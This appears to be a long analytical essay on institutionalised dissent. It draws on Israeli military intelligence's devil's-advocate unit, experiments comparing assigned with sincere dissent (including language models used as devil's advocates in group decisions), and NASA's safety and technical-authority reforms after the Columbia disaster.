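Kashi's other well-known dissent began as a classroom exercise. In April 2003 he was lecturing to naval intelligence officers, who asked for an example of how to start from a hypothesis and look for evidence. They chose to examine whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli warships. The accepted view was that it could only fire artillery out to sea and hope for a hit. Kashi asked whether Iran had a suitable missile, and the class answered that Iran made them. He asked whether Iran would refuse to share one, when it had already given Hezbollah rockets with a range of 250 kilometers. Then he asked whether Hezbollah would turn it down, and the class laughed. He concluded that either Israel had not collected the evidence or its analysts had not understood evidence they already had.

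Back at his office, he searched the databases and found several reports that Hezbollah had coastal missiles. Some pointed to the C-802, a long-range anti-ship missile. The next day he wrote to the research department of naval intelligence, with copies to AMAN's research offices. Nobody answered. He put the question in a file of unsolved puzzles and checked it every month for three years without finding anything new, but he did not write to the navy again.

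On 14 July 2006, two days into the war, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the ships. Most said no, but a lieutenant colonel said yes, mainly on gut feeling, and wrote to his colleagues about it at midday. That evening a missile hit INS *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four people on board. Another Israeli ship had switched on its electronic warfare equipment, which diverted the missile fired at it, so a simple precaution was available to any captain who knew of the threat.

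AMAN then discovered that naval intelligence had drafted a reply to Kashi in July 2003 and never sent it. The draft said that naval intelligence knew of the reports, but that it made no sense for Iran to give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organization. Kashi had rebutted this assumption in class, and even a short exchange of letters might have exposed it. The navy's investigators went on to blame the lack of any warning intelligence. Kashi heard by chance that the chief of staff was about to review their findings, got himself admitted to the review and described his letter. The intelligence part of the inquiry was then redone. The unit could easily have sent a second letter, and Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza ask whether it should have checked what became of the first or whether sending it was enough.

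Hamas's victory in the Palestinian election of January 2006 would be another good test, since Israeli intelligence had generally expected the rival Fatah party to win. But the history's case studies don't cover the election, and its bibliography lists no paper by the unit on it. Without a paper dated before the vote, a claim that the unit foresaw the result should not count as a success.

### The Syrian reactor, 2006

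Israeli aircraft bombed a secret reactor near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, when construction was well advanced. The dissent that led to its discovery came from inside the research division, and the Revision Department got the question wrong.

In January 2006 Major Y., a section head in the division's technological branch whom the history identifies only by his initial, circulated a paper suggesting that Syria was building a reactor in that area. He had little evidence, and he had misjudged the two previous cases, believing that Iraq had an active nuclear program and that Libya did not. To protect himself, he labelled the paper "outside the box" and a basis for brainstorming, and he included the rival theory that Syria had no military nuclear program. He recommended searching images of the area for suspicious buildings near the river. AMAN's imagery analysts identified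 the right building that July.

Many colleagues thought somebody in Major Y.'s branch had lost his mind. The northern branch mocked the idea in a presentation, questioning in the title whether it had happened or was only a dream. Weeks before conclusive proof arrived, an outside expert told him in front of his officers that he was hallucinating and misleading Israel.

The Revision Department joined the argument in November 2006 by responding to a paper from the research division. It judged that Syria was secretly doing research with possible nuclear uses but was still at an early stage, because of how few people were involved and who they were. (A footnote dates the paper to November 2007, probably by mistake, since that is two months after the bombing.) This assessment is the unit's clearest documented error. It went further than the analysts who saw no program at all, but it would have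 reassured a minister who had to decide whether to act soon.

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza say the unit's failure was one of imagination, and they suggest that a small office covering every subject will struggle to match specialists. The case fits poorly with their argument that a culture of criticism needs an institution, because the best critics here were specialists whom nobody had appointed to disagree. Still, the institution had given Major Y. a respectable name for his dissent. He said he had deliberately presented his paper as a kind of *ipcha mistabra* so that he would not look foolish or irresponsible.

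### Egypt and Syria, 2010 to 2011

Until 2008, the main gap in the unit's powers was that nobody had to answer it. That year AMAN's director, Amos Yadlin, began requiring the research division to respond in writing to every formal contrary paper, and the director or the head of research to chair a discussion of it.

Two years later Yadlin asked the unit for such a paper on Egypt. President Hosni Mubarak was in poor health, and the research division expected a successor from within the existing leadership. It considered a military coup or a takeover by the Muslim Brotherhood unlikely. In its paper of 25 August 2010, the unit argued that the security establishment did not want Mubarak to pass on power by inheritance. It said public anger was building and would probably break out in his last days or after his death, letting the generals take over.

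The division circulated no response and held no discussion, although the unit asked for one. Yadlin's departure that November may be part of the reason. But the head of the southern branch invited the unit to present its case, and most of his researchers attended on 17 January 2011. When they asked the unit's officers what they really thought, the officers said they agreed with the branch that an orderly succession was likely, but saw a greater risk of mass protest than the branch did.

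The revolution began eight days later, and Mubarak fell in February. The unit had been right about the anger and the army's willingness to drop him, but wrong about the trigger, his death, since he lived for another nine years. Its officers had not considered the scenario the most likely one. Like everyone else in AMAN, they had also failed to stress the trends undermining governments across the region.

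When protests spread to Syria in March 2011, the unit argued within days that President Bashar al-Assad would survive because Syrians feared chaos and sectarian fighting. It maintained this view in a series of papers. In June the research division judged that his regime would probably not last and that a Sunni-dominated government would probably replace it in the medium to long term. A year later the division replaced this forecast with five scenarios without probabilities.

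Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, writing while Assad still held most of Syria, credited the unit with the better forecast, though not necessarily for the right reasons. Assad had needed Russian and Iranian intervention to survive, and in December 2024 he fell to a rebel coalition led by Sunni Islamists. The unit was right about the crisis of 2011, but the division was right in the long term. Neither had set a deadline for its forecast, so which one counts as correct depends on the period being judged.

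### The five tests

The third row concerns Major Y.'s warning, because in that case the unit was not the one giving it.

| Dissent | Written down | Reached the person who decides | Reasoned answer | Could change an action | Reopened on new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1998–2000 | Yes | Yes: AMAN's leaders and Barak's office | Yes at first, but no recorded reply to the paper of mid-May 2000 | Yes, though Barak had already decided | Yes, though AMAN kept its estimate |
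| Anti-ship missile, 2003–2006 | Yes | No: it stopped at naval intelligence | No: drafted but never sent | Yes: ships could use electronic warfare | No: the navy's staff meeting did not take up the letter |
| Syrian reactor, 2006 | Yes | Yes: AMAN's director heard both views | Yes, mixed with ridicule | Yes: it led to the imagery search | Yes |
| Egypt, 2010–2011 | Yes | Yes: the director had asked for it | No, despite the rule of 2008 | Unclear | Only at an inquiry after Mubarak fell |
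| Syria, 2011 | Yes | Not recorded | None recorded | Unclear | The division changed its forecast after a year, for unstated reasons |

Having a permanent unit guaranteed a written record but not an answer, even after Yadlin made answering compulsory. The most successful warning came from a man who could propose a specific next step, which was to check whether there was a strange building by the river. Any colleague could do that, whatever he thought of the theory.

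In two of the five dissents, the unit argued that AMAN was exaggerating a danger, in the case of Lebanon, or a change, in the case of Syria, so these were not warnings in the strict sense. A unit whose job is to contradict its colleagues will sometimes argue for calm, so it would be a mistake to treat all its objections as alarms.

### Why a hit rate misleads

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza think the unit should not be judged by how often it was right. If it were more accurate than the analysts, they point out, the obvious step would be to replace the whole research effort with one small department.

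Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that analysts judge 1,000 possible dangers to be absent and are wrong about 2% of them. Suppose also that the unit dissents from 60% of the wrong judgments and 10% of the right ones.

| | Analysts wrong | Analysts right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit dissents | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Unit agrees | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 dissents are correct, but a dissent still raises the chance that the analysts are wrong from 2% to about 11%. Whether to act then depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution is certain to prevent a loss of 100 million shekels, it is worth taking after a dissent as long as it costs less than about 11 million. Without a dissenting unit, the limit would be 2 million.

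This is why dissent of the same quality can justify one response but not another. Switching on a ship's electronic defenses is a tiny burden compared with losing the ship, so the navy could have acted on Kashi's letter even if it thought he was probably wrong. Calling up Israel's reserves is so expensive that an 11% chance of war might not justify it, though that chance could justify cheaper steps.

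Judging the unit by its hit rate would also encourage it to keep quiet. If it dissented on just 2 of the 20 errors and 1 of the 980 correct estimates, two of its three dissents would be right, but it would miss 18 errors. A dissent is informative to the extent that the unit objects more often when the analysts are wrong than when they are right. In the earlier example, it objects six times as often. If the unit dissents on everything, the chance of error after a dissent is still 2%, so the fact that it dissented carries no information and a reader has only the arguments to go on.

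The same is true of a dissent written to order. Yadlin asked for a contrary paper on Egypt, so its existence showed that he was curious about the succession, but not what the unit believed. The officers' answer on 17 January was more informative because they were free to say that the branch was right.

### How far secrecy distorts the record

Outsiders cannot tell from the public record how often the real unit objected to estimates that turned out right, or how often it let wrong ones pass, so they cannot determine whether it resembles the unit in the example. When Yadlin issued his procedure, the unit was producing many dozens of papers a year, only a few of them formal contrary papers. At fifty papers a year, it would have written about 1,400 between 1983 and 2011, but outsiders can follow only five or six arguments.

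Most of the unit's other dissents are not public, and some are known only by title. The bibliography compiled by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza lists an October 1984 paper called "Unilateral Withdrawal from Lebanon – Why Not?", more than thirteen years before Even's first. It also lists a 1986 comment whose title includes the word "unnecessary" in brackets, and a 1994 paper on whether Syria might miscalculate because it felt threatened by Israel. Nobody can judge whether these were right without the texts and the official estimates they responded to.

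The known cases probably make the unit look better than it was. A false alarm usually leaves nothing to investigate, but a surprise leads to an inquiry, where someone recalls the warning letter from three years earlier. Sternberg also once headed the unit, which may have biased his account. Some successes may be missing because a warning that led to a quiet precaution may still be secret. But sympathetic writers with access to the archive would presumably have reported more clear successes if they had found many they could publish. To their credit, they included the reactor case.

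### Its director's trust, and competition over interpretation

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza divide the unit's five decades into four periods, according to INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), the English version of Kobi Michael's review of their history. For each period they consider the unit's contribution, its relations with AMAN's director and the research division, and its place in the organization. They find that the unit's ups and downs partly followed how much each director valued it, and that it works best when the director trusts its head. AMAN seems never to have quite settled what the unit was for. The history's bibliography lists more than a dozen documents on the unit's role and structure from 1984 to 1989 alone. Tamir Hayman, who directed AMAN from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the unit a civilian body. Civilians may depend less on the officers they criticize for promotion,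 but they may also have less influence with them.

Yadlin's tenure shows both the value and the limits of a director's support. He ordered the Egyptian paper, let Kashi join him at the missile inquiry and made replies compulsory, but the research division ignored the rule on replies.

INSS reports that the Mossad and the Shin Bet made limited attempts to set up similar units, which failed, as did several efforts to create one for the whole intelligence community. A joint unit would have had no single director to protect it, and the services had already shown, in their treatment of the prime minister's intelligence adviser, that they were willing to isolate an outsider.

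Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza conclude that the unit is valuable because it encourages "competition over the interpretation", which pushes analysts to sharpen their work and admit their assumptions. This conclusion is convenient for the unit's defenders, since nobody can check the unit's record. But that claim can be tested a little, because analysts who face real competition should answer objections, state their views more clearly or change their minds sooner.

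The argument over the Syrian reactor fits the claim well, but the competition was between two branches of the research division, and the unit had a small part in it. There was plenty of debate over Lebanon. By 4 May 2000 AMAN had come close to Kashi's view, suspecting that Hezbollah was trying to provoke a round of fighting that would make it harder for Israel to leave, but AMAN kept its main forecast. In the missile case the other side never replied, so there was no competition. On Egypt, the southern branch listened politely but, by the unit's account, stopped believing the regime was stable only after it had fallen. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza concede that the unit had little power to change estimates or the army's policy.

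After the unit had contradicted its forecasts on Syria for a year, the research division replaced a clear prediction with five scenarios without probabilities, and it was still working that way in 2014. This may have been an honest response to a confusing war, and there is no evidence that the unit caused it. But analysts who expect a challenge can also protect themselves by committing to less, which leaves a devil's advocate with no official view to attack.

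## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent, 1986 onwards

We can't tell from the AMAN cases whether readers discounted the Revision Department's papers because contradicting people was its job. Experimenters can test this more directly by keeping an argument the same and changing only what listeners know about the person making it. The results of such experiments mostly support the American intelligence managers who called devil's advocacy artificial, but other experiments suggest that an artificial critic is still better than none.

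### Devil's advocates compared with no dissent

Much of the early research came from business schools and compared how well different procedures helped a group choose a strategy. Under the consensus approach, members talk freely until they reach a decision they can all accept. Dialectical inquiry goes further than devil's advocacy because the critic must not only attack the first plan but also propose a rival one for the group to debate.

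In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared two forms of conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, with consensus. Groups using either form of conflict made better recommendations than the consensus groups and based them on better assumptions. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were happier, though, and more willing to accept their decisions.

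In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) tried to find out why conflict helped by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Agreeable discussion seems to have wasted much of what the abler members knew.

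The ranking of the two conflict methods is less certain. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no set way to solve it. This time the devil's advocacy groups produced the better assumptions, but they took longer to finish their plans.

The advantage of a devil's advocate over no critic has held up better. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory research showed that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that both techniques had outperformed an "expert-based" approach, which involves no conflict.

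A later experiment tested the method on a hidden profile, a task in which each member has a clue that the others lack, so the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues therefore recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, which are probably the teams that need it least.

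These comparisons show that criticism is better than none. None of them included a sincere dissenter, so they don't show how much is lost when the critic is acting under instructions.

### The same words from a sincere dissenter

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, took up that question in 1998. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her own account of two experiments. In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that participants would favor a low award, and all of them chose less than $150,000.

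Each participant believed she was reading the others' arguments, but the experimenters had scripted them all. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with her. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award out of conviction, or made the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Compared with them, participants who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

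The obvious objection is that participants did not know what the devil's advocate believed. The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), therefore used three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one privately agreed with the majority and that another believed the case she was assigned to argue, but they did not know the third's opinion. A fourth dissenter argued the same case sincerely, without being asked to. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible.

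The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did. The three advocates did not differ from one another on any measure, even though one believed the position they argued, and the listeners knew it, while another was only pretending.

In all four conditions, however, the dissenter was an accomplice typing from the same script. Nemeth and colleagues varied only what people believed about the dissenter, so their experiment cannot show whether someone with real convictions finds better arguments or presses them harder. It isolates the effect of the dissenter's perceived role, and a permanent devil's-advocate office cannot hide its role. AMAN's shadow papers, in which the unit's officers report their own conclusions, may have the same problem, although a shadow paper is free to agree with the analysts, while Nemeth's advocates were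 told to disagree.

### Groups that really disagreed

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, the German team of Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) used people's existing opinions instead of scripts. They recruited 201 employees and managers and sorted them into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. Half the conditions included a devil's advocate, so the team could compare real disagreement with the assigned kind.

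They measured how far each group then favored information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Because the participants were working adults who held their views before the discussion began, the result is a useful check on Nemeth's experiments with scripted dissenters. It also matters to intelligence agencies and shuttle managers, who need to choose well what to find out next. Linda Ham's team had stopped looking for information about the foam strike because team members thought they already knew what it meant.

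The two kinds of dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Three-person groups divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement among their members and a devil's advocate. Plausibly, the formal role made it acceptable to object, and the member who actually disagreed had a real objection to raise. Major Y. used the role in much this way when he presented his reactor paper as a kind of *ipcha mistabra*.

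Psychologists have not settled whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. A curriculum vitae from Grand Valley State University in Michigan lists a paper in preparation by Smith and Murray on whether assigned and authentic dissent produce divergent thinking equally well. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, start from the premise that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. In four studies with 1,481 participants, they developed a 26-item questionnaire to measure how inclined a person is to take the role. Both positions are defensible because one group of researchers compares a devil's advocate with no dissenter at all, while the other compares him with a sincere one.

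### Why an assigned objection loses force

The simplest explanation is that listeners discount what the speaker says because they know she is playing a part. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth adds that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. An opponent who actually holds a position can change her mind, so it is worth working out what would persuade her.

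It is reasonable to discount a requested objection somewhat, like the Egyptian paper that Yadlin asked for, because it does not show what the speaker believes. But this cannot explain the response to the devil's advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere. Participants responded as if she were acting, although they had as much reason to take her seriously as they had with the ordinary dissenter.

A second explanation is defensive thinking, and Nemeth's first experiment supports it best. Participants who faced a devil's advocate responded by building a stronger case for what they already thought.

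The third explanation is a *reassurance effect*, in which people who have heard the other side feel that they have done their duty and become surer of their first opinion. Richard Betts feared this when he warned that an organization could cite its devil's advocate as proof of having considered the alternatives. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they identified confidence as an important link between the kind of dissent and the search for information. Presumably real disagreement lowers people's confidence more than assigned disagreement does, which makes them more likely to look at evidence on both sides.

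That does not show that a devil's advocate makes people more confident than they would have been without one. Nemeth reports that people in the first experiment had more self-justifying thoughts with a devil's advocate than with a sincere dissenter, but she does not say how the devil's advocate compared with no dissent at all. The business-school results also count against the idea that assigned dissent usually does harm. Betts's fear is reasonable for an organization that holds the hearing as a formality, but there is little laboratory evidence for it. An agency could easily test it by having leaders write down how likely they think an attack is before and after reading a contrary paper.

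### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model acting as devil's advocate is an extreme case of assigned dissent, because everyone knows it has been instructed to object. But it has no career at risk and can keep objecting however unpopular that is. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that brought one into groups making decisions with AI assistance.

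The experiment closest to the problem of October 1973 concerns a junior outnumbered by seniors. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The briefings steered seniors toward a safe choice and juniors toward a bold one. Juniors were also told that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount. Each group had two 20-minute discussions, one about promoting a team leader and one about hiring a contractor.

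One of the two discussions had no AI. In the other, a language model, GPT-4o, posted a counterargument every eight turns. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it would reword and post as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this feature. Lee and colleagues expected it to protect juniors, since the seniors could not tell that a person in the group disagreed.

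| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI argues on its own | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The hidden channel backfired. Juniors watched seniors dismiss opinions that were really the juniors' own, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This reverses Nemeth's result, since a sincere objection carried less weight when it came from a speaker nobody thought sincere. Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, so the exact ratings are unreliable, but the drop is large and what participants said in interviews explains it. A newer model might argue better than GPT-4o, but that would not help much with seniors who ignored the AI because it was a machine.

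The model that argued on its own made the discussion more pleasant for juniors but gave them little power. Across the experiment, about 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference. One junior in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a related study of a language-model devil's advocate, felt less alone because someone else had a different opinion. Two interview remarks in that paper also appear almost word for word in Lee and colleagues' paper, so the studies probably share some participants and should not count as independent confirmation.

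Groups did make better decisions with help from GPT-5 in an experiment by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. When it wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately.

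It is unknown how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy, because the groups received it together with summaries and prompts. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting a last holdout to agree, which is nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate is for.

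*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator that only helped with discussion got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the decisions. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether the devil's advocate explains the difference in their results.

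Córdova and colleagues note that their participants did not all start out favoring the same wrong candidate. AMAN's leaders in October 1973 did share one wrong theory, which is the harder case. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 three-person groups. They report that groups without dissent, whose members all began with the same poor choice, struggled to find the right one.

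### Permanent offices, careers and secrecy

People in these experiments usually meet a dissenter once, for less than an hour, whereas AMAN's analysts deal with the same small office for years. The analysts may learn that its officers are careful and worth hearing, or learn to skim its papers, and a single session cannot show which. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed middle managers over time, but in a laboratory, where nobody's reputation depended on the estimate being challenged.

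The unit also chooses when to object, and that choice is informative, while a devil's advocate in an experiment has no such choice. Its papers take much longer to prepare than a few lines typed into a chat. Nemeth makes an exception for this kind of work. She told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where someone spends several days writing a memo on why a decision already made is wrong and then has to defend it under questioning. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get, because the writer starts to see the drawbacks himself. However, this is one firm's practice, and she offers no controlled comparison.

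A more serious problem with the comparison is that it leaves out the risk to a dissenter's career. Nemeth's sincere dissenter was an accomplice who always spoke up and risked nothing by doing so. Rodney Rocha believed that NASA needed the pictures of Columbia's wing, but he didn't send his e-mail. An experiment that supplies a sincere dissenter can't show whether one would speak up in a real organization. Where fear keeps people quiet, the choice is often between an appointed critic and none, and the evidence favors appointing one.

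Members of a hidden-profile group are free to tell one another everything they know, and if they do, the facts point to one right answer. Intelligence officers, by contrast, may be unable to reveal a source even to colleagues, and the facts they hold may fit both an exercise and an invasion. A critic in that position has to ask readers to take part of his case on trust. Nemeth's experiments suggest readers will be slow to do so if they know his job is to disagree.

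## NASA's technical authority and dissent channels after Columbia, 2003 to 2009

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) recommended that NASA put an independent authority in charge of the shuttle's technical requirements. The board wanted engineers to be able to withhold approval, which is harder to ignore than an argument. NASA created such an authority, replaced it with a weaker one by 2007, and wrote a procedure for dissent into its program rules.

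### Why the reforms after Challenger failed

NASA had already reorganized its safety staff after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into that accident, recommended a safety office that was independent of the programs and whose head reported to NASA's administrator and had direct authority over safety across the agency. Administrator James Fletcher created a headquarters office in July 1986. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that its head could only set policy and give advice, and did not command the safety staff who worked on the shuttle. Most of their funding still came from the programs they oversaw. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticized this arrangement in 1990 and called for central funding, which NASA never introduced.

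In practice, a program decided how much safety work to "buy" from a NASA center. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters simultaneously. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters in which he assessed his own work. The safety staff could not do their own detailed analysis, so they had to either accept the program's engineering or argue with people who knew more. This probably explains their silence about the foam strike on Columbia better than timidity does.

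After Challenger, NASA also set up a Safety Reporting System through which employees could report hazards anonymously. In 2002 a task force warned that some reporting mechanisms might not protect workers' anonymity. But even perfect anonymity would not have helped the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, because they needed to argue about what the foam strike meant, which is hard to do anonymously.

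The same task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. CAIB considered this solution imperfect but agreed that somebody independent should be able to stop launch preparations. It also wanted that person to be able to step in after launch if something went wrong.

### What CAIB took from the Navy

The Navy began SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Naval Reactors, a separate organization, runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. In both programs, the people who control the technical requirements and can waive them are not responsible for cost or schedule. Naval Reactors also makes the engineers who control the requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office.

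Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, insists on hearing minority opinions. Its leaders teach that when nobody dissents, management has to do the critical examination itself. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) similarly wrote of NASA that a leader's best response to unanimous agreement is to play devil's advocate. Because managers have this job at Naval Reactors, subordinates have to answer their questions, whereas Israeli military intelligence (AMAN) gave it to a small office that analysts could ignore.

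CAIB's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that supports Air Force launches. It checks each rocket from design onward and sends the Air Force a formal letter stating whether the rocket is ready. CAIB credited this process with reducing the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but did not say whether it had allowed for differences between the rockets. The Navy's record is more impressive, with no reactor accident in more than 5,500 reactor-years. But Naval Reactors also trained its people relentlessly and kept each director for at least eight years, so no one can tell from its record how much the separation of powers contributed.

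NASA was already studying these practices when it lost Columbia. Its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had started an exchange with the Navy, and the two organizations' interim report is dated 20 December 2002, less than four weeks before Columbia's launch.

### The powers in recommendation R7.5-1

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* call for a technical authority (R7.5-1) to develop and maintain the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement. The shuttle program had previously controlled waivers as well as cost and schedule. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these items, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

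The authority would also own the systems for reporting hazards, analyze trends and carry out integrated hazard analysis, which examines how the parts of a vehicle can endanger one another. By 2001 the program had stopped requiring Boeing, the responsible contractor, to do this analysis, and Boeing analyzed each subsystem separately. Separate analyses can miss dangers that involve more than one part of the vehicle, such as foam from the tank hitting the orbiter's wing.

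The technical authority would also have the power to decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA's problem database recorded foam strikes on the heat shield only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies. If a manager decided that a strike was not an anomaly, an engineer who later searched the database for a trend would not find it. CAIB wanted to take that decision away from people responsible for launching on time.

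The authority would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and would approve the terms for recertifying the fleet if NASA wanted to keep flying it past 2010. Headquarters would fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or program cost. Under two companion recommendations, the headquarters safety office would directly command the shuttle's safety staff, and NASA would reorganize its shuttle integration office to cover the whole vehicle, including the orbiter.

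Under CAIB's recommendation, NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the next launch and then report to Congress every year on its progress, but it could fly again before the authority was in place. The recommendation gave individual engineers no route of appeal, so if the authority's own experts were wrong, a lone dissenter would have been in much the same position as before.

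### Warrant holders, 2003 to 2005

The first new body was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which brought together specialists from across the agency to investigate urgent technical problems. It addressed CAIB's complaint that safety staff had no analysis of their own to rely on. But the center advised programs and did not control waivers, so a program could still proceed despite its findings.

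NASA next set up the Independent Technical Authority, under which the chief engineer delegated his authority to named experts called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter or its propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline. Each could set technical requirements and approve or refuse departures from them. They relied on a network of "trusted agents" around the agency to collect and analyze data. A headquarters fund paid for the work. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as the program manager, and headquarters settled any disagreement between them.

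According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), the system's first principle was that an individual, rather than an organization, exercised technical authority. This made one person accountable for each approval, but it also slowed work. As Discovery moved to the launch pad in April 2005 for the first flight since Columbia, some people complained privately about how long the risk evaluation was taking. Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia and now chaired the mission management team, praised the warrant holders for "a serious independent engineering evaluation".

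An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, checked NASA's progress. Fifteen of CAIB's 29 recommendations were conditions for flying again (Return to Flight Task Group, *Executive Summary*, 2005). The group judged that NASA had completed 12 of those 15 and raised no objection serious enough to stop the launch (Kestenbaum, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, National Public Radio, 2005). Its co-chair, the astronaut Richard Covey, thought NASA was accepting risk appropriately and had to fly to learn more.

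Seven of the 26 members of NASA's Return to Flight Task Group wrote a separate critique. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) argued that judging the recommendations one at a time gave a misleading impression of accomplishment. They accused NASA of still putting schedule ahead of safety, having lax engineering practices and being unwilling to learn from its mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*. They blamed a lack of consistent leadership. Another member told Spaceflight Now that individual observations should carry less weight than the group's joint assessment, but that NASA's leaders should seriously consider them.

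The two views are compatible, since NASA could complete most of a list without changing how its managers behaved, and Covey's group could approve the plan for the technical authority without knowing whether the authority would work. The critique came out on 17 August 2005, too late to influence Discovery's launch. During that flight, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off the tank.

### The Technical Authority, 2006 and 2007

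Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005. After Discovery's flight, he and the chief engineer began to move authority from the warrant holders to the engineering departments of NASA's centers. He explained the arrangement to the agency's executives in early 2006. The administrator would have three separate assurances before a flight. The engineering authority would certify that the requirements were good enough to make the flight safe, the program manager would certify that he had met them, and the safety organization would certify that the manager had done so.

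Griffin also wanted to clarify who controlled which requirements. Some people outside the programs believed they controlled all of them, including decisions about what a mission should accomplish. Griffin said those decisions belonged to the program side, and that outsiders could argue their case but only the administrator's office could overrule the program side. NASA also made the change so that authority would rest with departments that did technical work every day, rather than with individual experts spread across a virtual organization.

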